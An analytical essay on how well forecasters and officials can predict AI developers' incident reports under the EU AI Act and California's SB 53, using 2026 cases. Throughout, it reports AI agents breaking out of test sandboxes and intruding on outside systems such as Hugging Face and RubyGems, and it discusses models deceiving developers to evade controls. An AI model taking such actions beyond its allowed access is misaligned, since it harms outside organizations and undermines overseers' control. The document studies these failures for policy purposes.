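In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Later that year, the license for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded people and companies based in the EU. The case is only a loose precedent because Meta's main complaint was about data protection, not a reporting duty. Still, it suggests asking whether a company will withhold a named product rather than whether it will leave the whole market, which costs far more.

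### Which incidents reached a regulator

During internal testing and training in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents interfered with outside organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account, saying that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

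| Incident | What regulators received | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | No formal report to the EU as of mid-September | Independent researchers, in September |
| German-language website, spring | A report to the EU on an undisclosed date; accounts conflict | Researchers and Reuters, in September |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | An email to the Australian government a month after discovery; OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU | Press reports, in September |
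| Hugging Face, July | A report to the EU; California said none was due | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report on it.

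News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German website. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed it had. OpenAI may have filed late, or Euractiv may have relied on an earlier answer. The Commission would not give the filing date, as PYMNTS also noted, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met a duty that mainly requires speed. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they said anything publicly.

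Euractiv infers from the Hugging Face and RubyGems cases that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported what seems to be the worst one. Public exposure might also explain the pattern. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet, whereas the RubyGems incident remained unexplained for four months. Fear of a fine is a weaker explanation, because the Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2, after both incidents.

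Similar delays occurred outside the EU. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its message about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, disclosed incidents of their own within days of OpenAI's July announcement.

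A forecaster should therefore be wary of treating each disclosure as independent evidence of a company's openness. Once one developer had admitted a breach, others had less to lose by admitting theirs, and journalists had more reason to ask about them. These pressures may also make the few months after July 2026 a poor guide to how companies will behave once public attention fades.

### Whether anyone had a duty to report

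Even with the basic facts public, lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident in Europe. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of EU laws protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical things. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026, also published by LawAI) explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific use and didn't adapt it when they later added the rules for general-purpose models.

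The Commission's guidelines and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither is binding law, but signing the code made it harder for OpenAI to argue that no report was due. Meta had not signed, so a forecaster would have more reason to expect a report from OpenAI than from Meta after an identical breach. The public decision to sign can therefore help predict later conduct that depends on private facts.

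The Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before release. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports uncertainty over how it applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a model is placed on the market.

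An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model broadly on July 9, during the incident. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident.

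California's definition is even narrower. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide the fourth kind into three conditions: the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and the episode must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They consider the first two arguable and the third the hardest to meet.

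A developer must report only if all three conditions hold. If a lawyer puts their probabilities at 70, 70 and 30 percent and treats them as independent, the probability that the developer must report is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15 percent. An official who asked only whether the models had deceived OpenAI would have greatly overestimated the chance that the company had to report.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's emergency services office decided the incident "did not meet the threshold". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it. He may be right, but he has an interest in defending SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

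### The missing compute figure

For SB 53's duty to report to apply, the incident must also involve a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. LawAI notes that public data does not establish whether OpenAI's internal model exceeds that threshold.

Suppose outside analysts estimate that a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and they are 90 percent sure that this is within a factor of four of the true figure. If their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale around that estimate, the model almost certainly exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a probability of about 98 percent), but it is much less clear whether it exceeds California's (about 27 percent).

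Developers used to publish more. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was clearly between the two thresholds. Analysts often have less information about a model that a company keeps for internal use, and may not know its size, its training data or even that it exists. In early July 2026, an outsider forecasting whether OpenAI would file a report in California would have needed to know that an incident was under way, which models were involved, how much compute OpenAI had used to train them, and how its lawyers would read the word "deceptive".

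### What is public about SB 53 filings

Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. According to LawAI, a developer need only describe the incident briefly, give its date, explain why the law covers it, and say whether it arose from internal use of a model.

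The question "Will any developer report a critical safety incident to California in 2026?" therefore can't resolve until the first summary appears. A question about a particular company may never resolve, since the summary will not identify who reported. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Legislators see more of the process than most forecasters do, so her remark suggests that a compliance rate will be hard to estimate from outside.

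The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In the one prominent allegation of a breach so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", which the group said required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. OpenAI denied any breach. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that this one could not.

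OpenAI's defense was weaker than it first appears. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called its own wording ambiguous and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. But the watchdog had not shown that the model could work independently for long periods. It argued that an earlier, weaker model had already led public rankings for autonomous tasks, which suggests the newer model had this ability but does not prove it. Whether the model had the ability was not quite private information, because OpenAI said it could not measure it reliably either.

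The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. It has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A forecast that the state would enforce SB 53 would need resolution criteria that specify whether an announced investigation is enough or a fine is required, since people might otherwise score it differently.

Outside investigators have filled some of the gaps. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the Hugging Face incident, but only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. According to Pho, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. The public could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the report but very little about when OpenAI knew of the incident, which matters because California's usual 15-day deadline starts when a developer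 discovers an incident.

### Enforcement and the checking of compute

The EU can compel more than California can. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and it was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, according to Fortune (2026). By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 developers in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

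The office is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Fischer and Presta say the office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. OpenAI had still filed a report, so a forecasting question only about whether it would file should resolve "yes". An official who cares about report quality needs a second question, such as whether the regulator will ask for missing information within 60 days.

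According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, developers that ignore the office's requests or give misleading answers face fines, and the office can evaluate a model directly and ask for access to its source code. But testing what a model can do doesn't reveal how much compute its developer used to train it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

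Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. An inspector could use these records to catch a large lie, but they don't cover a developer's own data centers, and nobody combines them across providers. They are also too coarse to settle close cases. Suppose an inspector finds that a developer ran 50,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, they performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. If they averaged 35 percent, they performed about 0.91 × 10^26, just below it.

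Counters built into the chips could settle such cases, but Ansari cites estimates that they will take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Until then, a developer close to a threshold has some room to choose the more convenient assumptions. Ziosi calls California's approach "trust but verify", but the means of verifying compute are mostly not available yet.

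### Three ways a forecast can fail

In June 2026, no outside forecaster could have given a well-founded probability that OpenAI would report the RubyGems incident, because hardly anyone outside the company knew that its agents were involved. Better pooling of forecasts would not have helped. A whistleblower might have helped, as might a rule requiring developers to confirm regularly that they had nothing to report.

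Most of the important facts about the Hugging Face incident were out once OpenAI had published its account and METR had investigated, but Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that it was still unclear whether the AI Act had required a report. The remaining uncertainty was legal, since more information about the models would not settle whether "property" includes data. An official facing such uncertainty can ask lawyers for separate probabilities under each reading of the definition, or rewrite the definition before adopting the rule.

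Google's and Meta's decisions on the European code were mainly strategic choices. Both companies had the same text and deadline, and both had criticized an earlier draft, yet Google signed and Meta refused. Each company's private estimate of its costs probably played a part, but forecasters did not have to account for a hidden incident or a disputed definition. Role-playing, studying past behavior and distinguishing complaints from stated intentions are most likely to help in cases like this.

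These causes can combine. If an incident is secret and the duty to report it is unclear, a developer can choose the reading that lets it stay silent, and an outsider who sees no report can't tell which cause was responsible. Separating the causes in advance still helps an official decide whether she needs an investigator, a lawyer or a better model of the company's interests.

### Incidents missing from the record

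All these problems also affect the record used to score forecasts. Suppose the law requires developers to report 20 incidents. They report six of the eight that become public and none of the 12 that stay secret. The visible reporting rate is 75 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent. A forecaster who gave every incident a 75 percent chance of being reported would have a Brier score of 0.19 on the visible cases and 0.41 on all 20.

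The bias can run the other way in California, where a company may report an incident confidentially and the public may never hear of it, so the public record would make developers look less compliant than they are. Without knowing how many incidents and how many reports are hidden, an official can't be sure whether to correct the rate up or down.

The public record of containment failures can change quickly, as it did in the summer of 2026. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and warned that the silence of Google, Meta and others didn't mean they had none. Meta disclosed one within days and Google in September. A forecasting question on whether Google's models had broken into another company's systems by August 31 would have resolved "no" on the evidence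 available that day. A forecaster who had put the probability at 5 percent would have received an excellent score, even though the correct answer was "yes".
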